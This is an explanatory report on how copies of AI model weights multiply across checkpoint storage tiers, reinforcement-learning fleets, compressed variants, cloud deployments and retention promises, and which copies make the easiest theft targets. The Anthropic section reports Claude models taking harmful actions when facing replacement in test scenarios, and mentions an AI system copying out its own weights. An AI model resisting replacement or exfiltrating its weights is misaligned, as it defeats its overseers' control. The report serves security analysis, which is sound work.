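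A run that saves every few minutes needs software to delete its old checkpoints, and even a low error rate would leave some behind. At a hypothetical failure rate of one in a thousand, 20 of the 20,000 complete checkpoints would remain. They would add little risk if they stayed behind the same controls as the current checkpoint, but more if the company later moved them or relaxed its protection of the storage because the run was over.

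Failures can also interrupt a save, leaving a checkpoint with some of its shards missing. In Epoch's model, the Llama 3 run spent about 1% of its time saving, so if failures came at random, about four of the 419 would have interrupted a save. An incomplete checkpoint can't restart the run, but it may still contain a large part of the weights. Clean-up software that looks only for old, complete checkpoints would miss it.

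## Tiered asynchronous checkpointing: from GPU memory to remote storage

A checkpoint usually passes through several levels of memory and disk, called storage tiers, on its way to permanent storage, so clean-up software has several places to check. GPU memory is the fastest and smallest tier. It is followed by the ordinary memory of the machine that houses the GPUs (host memory), that machine's own drives, a file system shared by the whole cluster, and a remote object store, which is a cloud service that keeps files in named containers called buckets. Saving straight to the slowest tier would leave expensive GPUs idle, so many large runs save asynchronously, meaning that training continues while software moves the copy down the tiers.

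*TierCheck*, a prototype from three Chinese universities, uses most of these tiers and specifies when it deletes each copy. *DataStates-LLM*, from Argonne National Laboratory and the Rochester Institute of Technology, focuses on getting data out of the GPUs without stopping them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the system that Reflection AI, an American company, used to train Beam, a model with 501 billion weights. Reflection AI published Beam's final weights, so its checkpoints matter here as an example of how a working system moves copies around.

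### From the GPU to host memory

A training step changes the weights and optimizer state only at the end, when the optimizer runs. Software can therefore copy them to host memory in the background while the GPUs process the next batch and compute the gradient. DataStates-LLM and Beam both work this way. Training then pauses only to list what needs saving, start the transfers, and wait for any unfinished copy before the optimizer runs.

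The pause is much longer with ordinary software. *DataStates-LLM* found that PyTorch's standard save function, which most training code uses in some form, spent about 22% of its time converting data into a file format. It then wrote at around 1 GB per second on machines capable of 10.

In the Argonne team's supercomputer tests, each machine set aside 80 GB of host memory for checkpoints. This held about one version from its four GPUs, at 10 to 15 GB per GPU. The software reuses this space, so a new save overwrites an old one.

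A copy must stay in host memory at least until the next tier has received it. Lockwood found that checkpoints in his 40 production runs reached shared storage at 50 to 200 GB per second. At those speeds, the 4.86 TB checkpoint of Llama 3 405B would take 24 to 97 seconds, and Beam's largest checkpoints, at 14.5 TB, would take one to five minutes. The data may stay in host memory longer, until another save overwrites them or the machine loses power.

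Whoever controls a machine's operating system can read its host memory and can probably also get the weights from its GPUs, so the extra copy in host memory adds little risk of its own. But the company training the model isn't always the one in control. Reflection AI mentions that its provider fixed the power faults that took down some of its machines, so another company had access to the hardware.

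In Beam's system, a separate program on each machine writes the checkpoints to storage, independently of the training job. Reflection AI built it this way so that a storage fault couldn't freeze training, and so that a checkpoint already in host memory could still reach storage after a crash. But it also means that stopping the training job doesn't remove the weights from the machine's memory or stop the program from writing them elsewhere. Someone who shuts down a run because they suspect an intruder would have to stop this program too.

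### A neighbour's memory and the local drive

A checkpoint in host memory survives a crash of the training program but not the loss of the machine, so *TierCheck* keeps a second copy in the memory of a neighbouring machine. The machines form a ring, and each one sends its part of the checkpoint to the next. The neighbour is in the same rack because copying within a rack is faster and whole racks rarely fail. If a whole rack does fail, training can resume from a checkpoint in remote storage.

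Sending the full state after every step would overload the network, so the system takes a full checkpoint, called a base checkpoint, every 50 steps by default. In between, it records the gradient from each step in compressed form. For large blocks of weights, it keeps only the largest entries of the gradient, about 1% of them, and stores each as a 16-bit value with a 32-bit position. After a failure, the system loads the latest base checkpoint and reapplies the recorded gradients in order.

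For a model with 20 billion weights, one step's record is about 1.2 GB, and a base checkpoint is roughly 245 GB. The records contain only changes to the weights, so they are of little use to a thief who doesn't also have the base checkpoint they follow, which contains the full weights.

To avoid slowing the training traffic, the software cuts each base checkpoint into pieces of at most 256 MiB and spreads the transfer to the neighbour over many steps. If the transfer is still running when the next base checkpoint is due, training pauses until the transfer finishes.

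Storing a copy of its neighbour's state makes each machine more valuable to an attacker, but the difference is small on a large cluster. In the prototype's test on four machines, each machine held its own quarter of the state and its neighbour's, or half in total. On a thousand machines with the state spread the same way, each machine's share would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both copies are lost when the rack loses power.

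A copy on a machine's own drive lasts longer than either. It survives a restart and stays on the drive if someone removes the machine from the cluster. The Snowflake run described earlier used this tier, and Lockwood suspects many others do. The systems from Argonne and the Chinese universities skip it, although each machine at Argonne had two 1.6 TB drives.

Keeping checkpoints on local drives can also expose them to the staff who repair the hardware. Reflection AI describes a service that automatically takes faulty machines out of use and may hand them to the vendor if restarting them doesn't help. Its report doesn't say that Beam's machines kept checkpoints on their drives. On a cluster that does keep them there, a machine sent for repair could leave with part of a recent checkpoint unless the drive was encrypted or erased first. Machines fail so often in large runs that this can't be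 rare.

### The upload to shared and remote storage

*TierCheck* uploads a small marker file with each GPU's shard to distinguish complete uploads from interrupted ones. One process checks that all the markers are there, then writes a final marker to show that the checkpoint is complete. Recovery software ignores any checkpoint without the final marker, but the published clean-up rules don't mention the shards that a failed upload leaves behind.

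DataStates-LLM writes from host memory directly to a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers. A checkpoint of a model with 13 billion weights consisted of 204 files on four machines. The training software saved the 16-bit weights, which took up 25 GB, in separate files from the 148 GB of 32-bit optimizer data. A thief would therefore not have to extract the weights, the smallest useful copy of the model, from the rest of the checkpoint.

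At this tier, control usually passes from the people who run the training to the people who run the storage. Beam's machines used a storage cluster from VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. The cluster slowed down or became unreachable several times during the project. Reflection AI says its "partners" promptly fixed the problems, two of which came from changes to the network. Outside staff evidently had some administrative access to the storage or to the network in front of it, though Reflection AI doesn't say in the report whether they could also access the files.

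Meta's storage is built on its own system, Tectonic, which spreads data in coded fragments over many disks so that it can rebuild a file when some disks fail. Meta says it trained Llama directly on Tectonic, through an interface that made it look like an ordinary file system. Newer training is slowly moving to Meta's object store, which is built on top of Tectonic.

Meta's storage clusters serve all of its products, including Facebook, Instagram and its advertising systems. Access rules can keep the advertising team from reading model weights stored there, but a flaw in those rules or a stolen administrator's account could expose the weights along with everything else.

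Three of Meta's changes to the object store affect how many copies exist or how easily the company can watch them:

- The older design kept copies of data around the world by default, so that a file would survive the loss of a whole region. Meta now runs a regional version next to the GPUs, which should mean fewer distant copies.
- Data used to pass through a central server on its way to the machine that asked for it. Now the central server only looks up where the data are, and the machine fetches them directly from the storage servers. The central server can still record requests, but it no longer handles the data, so a cap on outgoing traffic would have to go somewhere else.
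- Spare memory on the GPU machines now serves as a cache for data that many GPUs want at once, such as model weights. On average, 80% of requests find their data there.

The last change creates more copies of the weights in memory, which a list of stored files wouldn't include. Meta describes expiry rules for cached training data but not for cached weights.

### Clearing out old copies

*TierCheck* explains why it can be unsafe for each machine to delete an old checkpoint as soon as it has saved a new one. Suppose a fast machine saves version 2 and deletes version 1 while a slower machine is still working on version 2. If the fast machine then breaks down, version 2 is incomplete, and the records needed to get from version 1 to version 2 may be gone too. The whole cluster then has to return to version 1 in remote storage and repeat the work.

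The prototype therefore waits until every shard of a new base checkpoint has reached remote storage. One process then notifies all the machines, which delete older base checkpoints from their own and their neighbours' memory. They also delete the gradient records from before that point, but keep the copies in remote storage for one more interval in case a replacement machine needs them.

In a test with a 20-billion-weight model, remote storage held 342 GiB just before a new base checkpoint arrived. Usage rose to 570 GiB while both the old and new base checkpoints were stored, then fell to 228 GiB, the size of one. Software that kept every save had accumulated five full checkpoints, or 1,140 GiB, by step 100. The published rules don't specify that the system deletes old base checkpoints from remote storage, but the drop to 228 GiB suggests that it does.

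A rule like this never deletes the last checkpoint of a run, because no newer one arrives to replace it. The last checkpoint is normally the best model, and someone has to decide separately what to do with it. (Deleting files from an object store has complications of its own, because the store may keep older versions.)

Beam's pretraining saved 7.7 TB every 250 steps. Its later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, saved 14.5 TB every two steps. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning would produce 725 TB if the company kept every checkpoint. It presumably deleted most of them quickly, but its account of checkpointing doesn't include a retention policy.

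### What the TierCheck tests measured

The prototype ran on 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs in four machines, with models of up to 40 billion weights. The paper's introduction gives a 62.8% to 82.7% reduction in checkpointing overhead compared with existing systems, but the detailed results give a wider range of 52.3% to 82.7%. The lower end comes from the comparison with Gemini, a research checkpointing system unrelated to Google's model of the same name.

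In this test, every system had to save after every step. That heavily favours *TierCheck*, which wrote mostly compressed gradients while the others wrote a full checkpoint each time. It still slowed training by 10.7% to 15.1%, which is more than most companies would accept. In a more realistic test, each system could slow training by at most 3.5%. *TierCheck* could then save every 5 steps, compared with every 11 or 12 for Gemini and DataStates-LLM and every 21 or 22 for CheckFreq, an older system. Saving about twice as often as the best competitors is a useful gain, but smaller than the headline percentages suggest.

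The team also measured how long each system took to load a checkpoint and repeat the lost work after a failure. These are the results for one model with 20 billion weights:

| System | Training program crashes | One machine fails | Whole rack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierCheck | 8.8 s | 18.4 s | 23.9 s |
| Gemini (research system) | 33.3 s | 33.3 s | 33.3 s |
| DataStates-LLM | 35.9 s | 35.9 s | 35.9 s |
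| CheckFreq | 60.5 s | 60.5 s | 60.5 s |

The Gemini figures are doubtful. Gemini's code isn't public, so the team wrote its own version from the published description. That version always recovers from the shared file system, even though the same paper says elsewhere that Gemini can recover quickly from local or neighbouring memory. A version that recovered from memory would presumably have come much closer.

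The recovered state is also only approximate, because the gradient records omit most entries. The team found that repeated crashes and recoveries didn't harm training, but tested this only on a model with 124 million weights. They argue that larger models should tolerate the approximation at least as well. A company spending tens of millions of dollars on a run might want more evidence before relying on that, and might keep full checkpoints at short intervals until then.

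Loading the checkpoint and repeating lost work are a small part of recovery at scale. Beam's pretraining on 6,144 GPUs restarted 103 times in 21.9 days. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, and 5.5 of those minutes were spent detecting the failure, shutting down and finding replacement machines. The GPUs then needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of their usual efficiency. In one restart that Reflection AI timed during reinforcement learning, loading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the total time.

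### Recovery from the memory of other GPUs

Because restarting wastes so much GPU time, some systems, including Meta's 100,000-GPU system, instead copy the current state from healthy GPUs. This works because large runs often train several replicas of the model in parallel on different data and combine their gradients at every step, which keeps the replicas identical. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began selling a version of this in December 2025 as "checkpointless training".

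AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* describes a recovery process that depends on when the failure occurs. If the GPUs are still computing the gradient, every replica returns to the state at the start of the step, and the replacement receives that state. If the optimizer is already running, the healthy replicas finish the update and then send the replacement the new state. Either way, the run repeats at most one step.

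To do this, the cluster has to hold at least two complete sets of the high-precision weights and optimizer state, which training software would otherwise split among all the GPUs to save space. AWS says each additional set takes about as much GPU memory as one checkpoint. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 0.4% of the run's total GPU memory. If GPU memory is too tight, the software can move its in-memory checkpoint to host memory.

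Viswanathan, in *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, reports that checkpointless training cut recovery time by 80% to 93% in Amazon's tests, from 15 to 30 minutes or more to less than two. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training* (2025), clusters with thousands of processors can spend more than 95% of their time on useful training. All of these figures come from Amazon, which sells the product.

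The name overstates what the product does. Viswanathan says it "reduces the need" for traditional checkpoints, and according to the documentation, the software loads one from storage whenever recovery from memory is impossible or fails. The whole job restarts if, for example, several machines fail at once. A table in the documentation also lists the permanent failure of a machine or GPU, which is fairly common on a large cluster, as a reason for a full restart.

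### Does recovery from memory reduce stored copies?

A run that can recover from GPU memory has less reason to write checkpoints to storage often. The interval formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. For Llama 3 405B, it gave a best interval of 231 seconds, assuming that every failure required a stored checkpoint. If the run could recover from 90% of failures using GPU memory, only a tenth would require a stored checkpoint, and the best interval would be √10 times longer, or about 12 minutes. The number of saves to storage in 54 days would fall from 20,200 to about 6,400. If the run could recover from 99% of failures using GPU memory, the number would fall to about 2,000.

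Tiering alone doesn't reduce how often full copies of the weights reach remote storage. The Chinese prototype's extra tiers speed up recovery and reduce lost work, but by default it saves a base checkpoint every 50 steps, about the interval the formula gives for Llama 3 405B. The team does allow for longer intervals.

Some failures make every copy in memory unavailable. Reflection AI reports that several power events made its entire fleet unusable. A planned shutdown of the whole cluster would also clear all GPU memory, so the team would have to save to storage first.

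Replication doesn't help with wrong values either, because replicas exchange results at every step and a wrong value in one can quickly reach the others. Training can also go wrong without a hardware fault. *DataStates-LLM* cites sudden jumps in the error of Google's PaLM and of GLM-130B, and says going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the training is the most workable remedy. The GPUs hold only the current state, so the earlier checkpoint has to come from storage.

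Saving less often leaves fewer deletions to go wrong, though it doesn't change how many checkpoints a company chooses to keep. At the earlier error rate of one in a thousand, 2,000 saves would leave about two forgotten checkpoints instead of 20. Saving less often also leaves fewer incomplete uploads.

In exchange, the cluster holds one more complete set of weights in GPU memory throughout the run. This is a good trade for security because the extra set is on machines that already hold the weights, under the same administrators, and it disappears when they lose power. A forgotten checkpoint in a storage bucket can outlast the run by years, and people who had nothing to do with the training may be able to read it.

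The hardest copy to remove is the one that protects against losing a whole site. It has to be out of reach of the site's fires and power cuts, so it may well end up in another data centre, with different staff and perhaps a different provider. It is therefore likely to be exposed to theft independently of the copies at the original site. The company can still encrypt it and hold the key elsewhere, so that the people who run the remote storage can't read it.

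## Kimi K2: copies made for reinforcement learning, evaluation and serving

Developers also copy a model's weights for reasons other than backup. After pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text, many continue with reinforcement learning, as Reflection AI did with Beam. The model's practice attempts at tasks, called rollouts, should come from a version close to the latest, so after each update developers have to copy the new weights to every GPU that generates text. Testing, fine-tuning and serving the model then need separate copies, some of them in other companies' data centres.

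*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on a model with about a trillion weights, describes the company's reinforcement learning system. Moonshot published the weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but a company with a secret model has to move its weights in much the same way.

### How Kimi K2's weights reach the GPUs that generate text

Many systems train on one group of machines and generate text on another. Moonshot uses the same machines for both, and the two programs take turns on the GPUs. One round works like this:

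1. The inference engine, the program that runs the model to produce text, generates rollouts. Meanwhile the training program's weights wait in host memory.
2. The training program takes over the GPUs and uses the rollouts to update the weights.
3. A third program, the checkpoint engine, runs alongside on every machine and copies the updated weights that the training program holds there.
4. The checkpoint engines broadcast these portions to one another, a piece at a time, until each has received the whole model.
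5. As each piece arrives, the inference engine copies out the part it needs.

Moonshot reports that a full weight update takes less than 30 seconds and happens once per round. It ruled out passing the weights through a shared file system because keeping the delay low would have needed several petabytes per second of total bandwidth.

Each GPU sets aside one buffer for loading pieces of the weights from host memory and two for the broadcast. While the inference engine reads from one broadcast buffer, the next piece arrives in the other. Moonshot wanted loading, broadcasting and reading to overlap, but loading and broadcasting together saturated the connections inside its machines, so it loads first and overlaps only broadcasting and reading.

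Moonshot later released the transfer program as open-source software. PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine*, the project's page on an index of Python software, reports that updating Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds. It also lists Moonshot's tests on Nvidia H20 GPUs, in which each copy of the model, at 8 bits per weight, was spread over 16 GPUs. Updating one copy took 15.45 seconds, and updating 16 copies on 256 GPUs took 21.50 seconds, only 39% longer. Transfer time therefore gives a company little reason to limit the number of copies. At 16 GPUs per copy, a thousand GPUs would hold about 60 complete models.

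Each update overwrites the last, so old weights don't accumulate. But every machine receives the complete model at every update, about 3 GiB at a time, although it keeps only a fraction. Moonshot accepted the extra traffic because the software was simpler and, in its experience, faster than sending each machine only its own part. A compromise of any one machine therefore probably puts the whole model at risk.

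*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a project from Meta and Harvard, reports that several other systems work the same way. Training and inference programs divide the weights differently, so a system that doesn't know exactly which weights go where has to send all of them to every machine. WeightBridge first works out which weights each machine needs, then sends only those. The team built it for speed, after finding that GPUs in one production workload spent up to 27% of their time waiting for weights.

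Sending less would also mean that fewer machines receive the whole model, but this would improve security only modestly. A 16-GPU copy of Kimi K2 occupies two eight-GPU machines, so an intruder would have to compromise two machines instead of one. Applied Compute, a company that has run reinforcement learning on Moonshot's later model Kimi K3, generates its rollouts with 4-bit weights. A copy then runs well on two machines and can fit on one, in which case there is no security gain because that machine has to hold the complete model however the weights are sent.

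Faster transfers also make theft harder to spot inside the cluster. vLLM (2026), an open-source serving project, reports moving Kimi K2 in 16-bit form, about 2 TB, from 32 training machines to 16 inference machines in 7.53 seconds. When the training machines send out a complete model at every update, a large transfer between machines is routine and doesn't suggest theft. A limit on outgoing data would have to apply at the edge of the whole cluster, including the machines that generate text.

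### Beam's separate fleets

Reflection AI separated training from text generation for Beam. The system's configured capacity reached 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating rollouts. The rollout machines read new weights directly from the training machines' memory and relay them to one another, so an update needs no file on disk. Each group of GPUs that runs a copy of the model checks the new weights before switching to them. The groups can switch at different times, so several versions of Beam can be running at once.

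The number of complete copies depends on how many GPUs share one. If each copy filled the 64 GPUs that Reflection AI normally uses in a rack, the rollout fleet would hold 134 copies. With eight GPUs per copy, the number the 16-bit model needs to handle its longest texts, the fleet would hold 1,072. Either way, the copies belong to one job and probably sit behind the same controls, so their risks of theft are far from independent.

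During training, Beam wrote and ran code in sandboxes, isolated environments that Reflection AI spread over more than 20 clusters, two clouds and four regions. The sandboxes don't need the weights. Reflection AI restricts their network traffic to protect outside systems and to keep the model from cheating on its tasks. These restrictions probably help protect the weights too, because the sandboxes run code that nobody has reviewed and send the results back to the system that runs the model.

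### Snapshots, branches and compressed versions

During reinforcement learning, teams save large checkpoints for resuming a run. They also export smaller copies to test the model's progress, as Snowflake did.

Some of these side products are complete models that users never see. Reflection AI trained two specialist versions of Beam, one mainly for coding, mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and one for conversation, following instructions and safety. It then trained an earlier checkpoint to imitate both, a technique called distillation. That stage needed the weights of both specialists and the student, about 500 billion for each model.

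The student became the released model, but the specialists remained valuable. The coding specialist scored 43.4 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and the student scored 40.2. On SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, the specialist scored 80.6 and the student 81.1. Reflection AI warns that scores can shift by a point or two between runs, so the two models are roughly equal at coding. In the distillation stage, the student learned its safety behaviour entirely from the other specialist. A stolen coding specialist might therefore refuse fewer harmful requests than the finished model, though Reflection AI didn't test this in its comparison of the two. A clean-up that treats all earlier versions as obsolete could leave behind a file that some thieves would prefer to the final model.

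Compression adds more copies. Reflection AI made 4-bit versions of Beam in four ways and ran benchmarks on all of them, so it produced three complete models of roughly 270 GiB each that it didn't choose. The released version was within about 1% of the 16-bit model's typical benchmark score. Making it took six hours on one eight-GPU machine, so a small team with access to the original could easily produce its own.

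Other derived models are poor substitutes for the full model. Beam's drafter, a helper model with 1.93 billion weights, speeds up serving by predicting the next few words for the full model to check. It depends on the full model's internal calculations, so it would be nearly useless alone. A smaller model distilled from a large one can run independently, but it only imitates the large model and is usually less capable.

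Test copies may also leave the company. In July 2026, before Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, vLLM (2026) explained that launch-day support depends on model and serving teams sharing details early and "testing real checkpoints". If any of those tests ran on the partners' own machines, the partners had the weights before the public did. This matters little when the developer is about to publish the weights anyway. A developer that keeps its weights secret could let outsiders run most tests by sending requests to the developer's servers, but people who adapt the serving software may need the weights themselves.

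### Copies in Amazon's cloud

OpenAI keeps the weights of its main models secret, but some of those models now run on another company's machines. According to Amazon (2026), OpenAI's models entered limited preview on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service offering models from many developers, on 28 April 2026. GPT-5.6 became generally available there on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September. In August, Bedrock also began offering approved customers GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version trained specially for cybersecurity, which presumably has a separate and particularly sensitive set of weights.

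According to Amazon's announcement of GPT-5.6, the models run on Bedrock's own inference engine, so AWS's machines must hold the weights, at least while answering requests.

Copies of GPT-6 Astra almost certainly exist in several places. AWS's documentation page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an endpoint in Oregon and options for routing requests across the United States or worldwide. AWS introduced this routing for GPT-5.6 in *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), which says that requests go automatically to multiple regions for higher throughput. A region needs the model to answer a request, so each participating region probably has at least one copy. Two smaller GPT-5.6 models also became available in two regions reserved for US government work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

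Most of Amazon's promises about these models concern customers' data. It says, for example, that nobody can read the prompts and outputs of the two cybersecurity offerings, and that it doesn't train models on data sent to Astra. These promises don't cover OpenAI's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat the secrecy of users' data and the secrecy of the model separately in a paper on running models inside protected hardware.

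In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS does claim "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights" for Mantle, Bedrock's newer inference system. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the services that handle weights use attestation, in which a security chip signs a record of the software running on a machine so that others can check it. AWS (2026) also told a conference on confidential computing that no person or system can log in to the underlying host machines or read the memory of the virtual machines that run on them. AWSInsider (2024) had already reported AWS's goal that infrastructure operators should be unable to access customers' AI data, including model weights.

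If the design works as AWS describes, it addresses much of the insider risk that RAND's experts worried about, because a disgruntled or bribed administrator cannot get in. Attestation is also better evidence than a promise because an outsider can verify it, but it shows only which software is running, and that software may have flaws. The engine has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the weights also have to travel from the developer to AWS. AWS's claims don't cover the developer's own staff and systems. After the second Fireworks break-in, a developer has reason to ask its cloud provider for details.

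Poolside, a company that makes AI models for coding, says that in an older type of deployment, its models remain encrypted in a Bedrock account that Poolside itself cannot access. A thief who broke into Poolside could not use the company's credentials to take that copy. Presumably Poolside would also have to rely on AWS to delete the copy and confirm the deletion. In *Run NVIDIA Nemotron and OpenAI GPT OSS models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS describes similar isolated accounts for its current engine. OpenAI's models on that engine may therefore have the same protection, but this is an inference.

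### Which copies make the best targets

Beam provides sizes for several kinds of copy:

| Copy | Size for Beam | How long it normally lasts | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning checkpoint | 14.5 TB | Until clean-up software deletes it | Weights mixed with much larger training data such as optimizer state |
| One copy in the rollout GPUs | About 934 GiB at 16 bits | Until the next update | Pieces spread over several GPUs |
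| Stored specialist or test model | About 934 GiB at 16 bits | Until somebody remembers it | A complete model, possibly with less safety training |
| 4-bit serving file | About 274 GiB | As long as the company offers the model | A complete model, ready to run |

The sizes come from Reflection AI, while the other columns are mostly inferences from how such systems work. The rollout size assumes 16-bit weights.

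The serving file is the most convenient to steal because it is about one forty-ninth the size of the reinforcement learning checkpoint, contains the finished version, and can be loaded by standard software. A copy in GPU memory is harder to use. As Jiang and colleagues explain, inference engines split, reorder and pack the weights to suit their own calculations, so the copy doesn't look like an ordinary model file. This isn't strong protection, because many engines are open source.

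GPU copies can also last longer than expected. In a rollout fleet, each update replaces the previous weights, but a serving fleet may hold the same weights for months. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a program that keeps weights in GPU memory while the serving engine restarts. It cut the loading time for one trillion-weight model from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. Because stopping the engine doesn't clear these weights, someone responding to a break-in would have to stop this program too.

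Moonshot's transfer program also lets machines that join a serving fleet late fetch the weights from the host memory of machines already running, which took 34.49 seconds in the 256-GPU test. A company can then add serving machines without leaving a model file on each one's drive, which improves security. But the running machines must be ready to send the weights to new ones, so the rules about which machines may join the fleet need as much care as the permissions on a storage bucket.

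A company can lock down its serving machines, as AWS claims to do, because they run fixed software and nobody has to open the model file by hand. Research copies are harder to lock down because researchers need to move files and try new code when they compare specialists, test compression methods or investigate a bad training run. Nobody has published theft rates for the two kinds of copy, but at a company that already guards its serving machines well, the research copies seem the more likely weak point, even if a serving copy is more convenient for a thief.

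## Anthropic's promise to keep old weights, and what it takes to delete a checkpoint

Research copies often survive because nobody remembers to delete them, but some old weights survive because a company has promised to keep them. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, applauded the move in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and wrote that it went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

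### What Anthropic promised to keep

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons for keeping old weights. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic wants to make retirement less likely to provoke this. Some customers prefer an older model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Anthropic's most speculative reason is that the models might have morally relevant interests that replacement affects. The Meditations on Digital Minds newsletter post *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a good precedent but argues that the case for it directly benefiting the models is weaker than it first seems.

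When Anthropic retires a Claude model, it switches off access to the model, which saves the cost of serving it. The company keeps the weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed 25 models, six of which the company had retired that year. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be on their servers.

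Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying subscribers, and to others on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic does not promise to do the same for other models.

The original announcement had the same wording in October 2026, but Anthropic has also published a looser version of the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. In the text online in June 2026, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says it will try to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. That would presumably mean handing them to another organisation, whose security Anthropic could no longer oversee.

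### The case for deleting

Anthropic called its promise a small and low-cost first step, which is fair as far as storage goes. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but if each of the 25 on its list had a trillion weights, one 16-bit copy of each would take 50 TB in total, about as much as ten full checkpoints of Llama 3 405B.

The announcement doesn't discuss theft. At the invented rate of 1% a year used earlier, an archive would have an 18% chance of at least one breach over 20 years. Anthropic could probably get the rate well below 1%, because a model that nobody runs doesn't need to be on a networked machine. Anthropic could keep the weights encrypted and offline, and divide the key among several people so that none of them could decrypt the files alone. It hasn't said how many copies it keeps, where they are or how it protects them.

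How much a theft would matter depends on what the thief wants. A competitor gains less from a stolen model as better ones appear. But a model good enough to help someone with a weapon stays just as useful for that when newer models come out.

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the promise. He imagines that a model turns out to have dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. The company must then be able to shut it down very quickly, for which he pictures data centres with petrol in their sprinkler systems. He argues that keeping the weights after such a shutdown could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case.

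The later exception for extreme cases might cover this situation, although the only example Anthropic gives is a legal duty. Destroying every copy would also prevent investigators from studying a model that had behaved dangerously. An offline archive seems a reasonable compromise for most models. Häggström's argument looks stronger for a model that could help someone kill very large numbers of people, because even a small chance of theft would be hard to justify.

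The promise doesn't cover the optimizer state, the thousands of intermediate checkpoints, or the specialist and test versions of a model, unless Anthropic puts one of them to significant use. Anthropic could keep the promise by storing one set of final weights per model and deleting everything else.

### What a training team normally keeps

Under a typical retention policy, software keeps the last few checkpoints of a training run for recovery and deletes the oldest as each new one arrives. It also keeps an occasional checkpoint, called a milestone, for much longer. Milestones let engineers go back to a point before a fault that initially went unnoticed, and they let researchers study how a model's abilities develop during training.

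Milestones kept only for testing don't need the optimizer state. Daily milestones from 54 days of training Llama 3 405B would take 44 TB as 16-bit weights, instead of 262 TB as full checkpoints. There would be just as many copies of the weights, and each would be easier to steal because the files are smaller, so a company ought to guard them at least as well as full checkpoints.

Frontier companies disclose very little about how they keep and delete checkpoints. Reflection AI's report on Beam gives no retention policy, Meta's paper on Llama 3 doesn't even give the interval between saves, and the deletion rules in *TierCheck* are for a research prototype. Anthropic's promise sets a minimum retention period for certain finished models but no maximum for any model or checkpoint.

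Cloud providers publish retention guidance, but they write it for ordinary business data and mostly to limit storage bills. AWS suggests automatically removing superseded versions of a file, perhaps after 30 days. Google advises customers to put short-lived files in a separate bucket with its recovery feature turned off. Recovery checkpoints are short-lived files of this kind, since software constantly writes and deletes them.

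### What a delete command leaves behind

Deleting a file from an object store may only hide it. Amazon's object store, S3, has an optional feature called versioning, which keeps old versions of a file when somebody overwrites or deletes it. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that an ordinary delete request in a bucket with versioning turned on adds an empty placeholder, called a delete marker, on top of the existing versions. The file then disappears from the normal listing, and anyone who requests it gets a "404 Not Found" error, but AWS still stores the data and charges for it.

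According to AWS's *Working with delete markers*, only a request that lists versions will show a delete marker and the versions it hides. Removing the marker restores the file. Destroying the data requires deleting each version by its identifier, and AWS allows only the bucket's owner to do that. A researcher who tidies up a shared bucket may therefore have permission to hide a checkpoint but not to destroy it.

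A rule that automatically expires checkpoints after two weeks has the same weakness. In a versioned bucket it only adds delete markers, and the owner needs another rule to remove the old versions. Overwriting a file also leaves its old versions in place. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* gives the example of a program that overwrites one file every minute and creates over ten thousand versions in a week. A training job that always saves under the name "latest" would appear to have one checkpoint, while the bucket held every checkpoint since the start of the run.

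Google Cloud's object store keeps deleted files for seven days by default, a feature called soft delete. Customers can choose another period, up to 90 days, or turn the feature off. Nobody can permanently delete a file during this period, and shortening it or turning off soft delete affects only files deleted after the change.

Suppose a run saves a 4.86 TB checkpoint every 40 minutes, the interval Lockwood observed in one large run, and deletes all but the latest three. The normal listing would show less than 15 TB. With the default window, the bucket would also hold the 252 checkpoints deleted in the past week, which total 1.2 PB.

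A company would probably notice the bill for storing 1.2 PB, but it is much less likely to notice one 810 GB set of 16-bit weights that somebody exported for a test and supposedly deleted. These leftover copies matter more than the much larger set of recovery checkpoints because they are small, complete and easy to use.

The recovery window helps defenders somewhat, because nobody can read a soft-deleted file without restoring it first. Restoring it creates a new live copy in the same bucket and can trigger a notification. A company could raise an alarm whenever somebody restores a model file, since this should happen very rarely.

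Some buckets also have retention locks, which block permanent deletion for a set period. With AWS's Object Lock, an ordinary request to delete a protected file returns a success message and adds a delete marker, but the file remains until its retention period and any legal hold have ended. A script that checks only for the success message would wrongly record the checkpoint as deleted.

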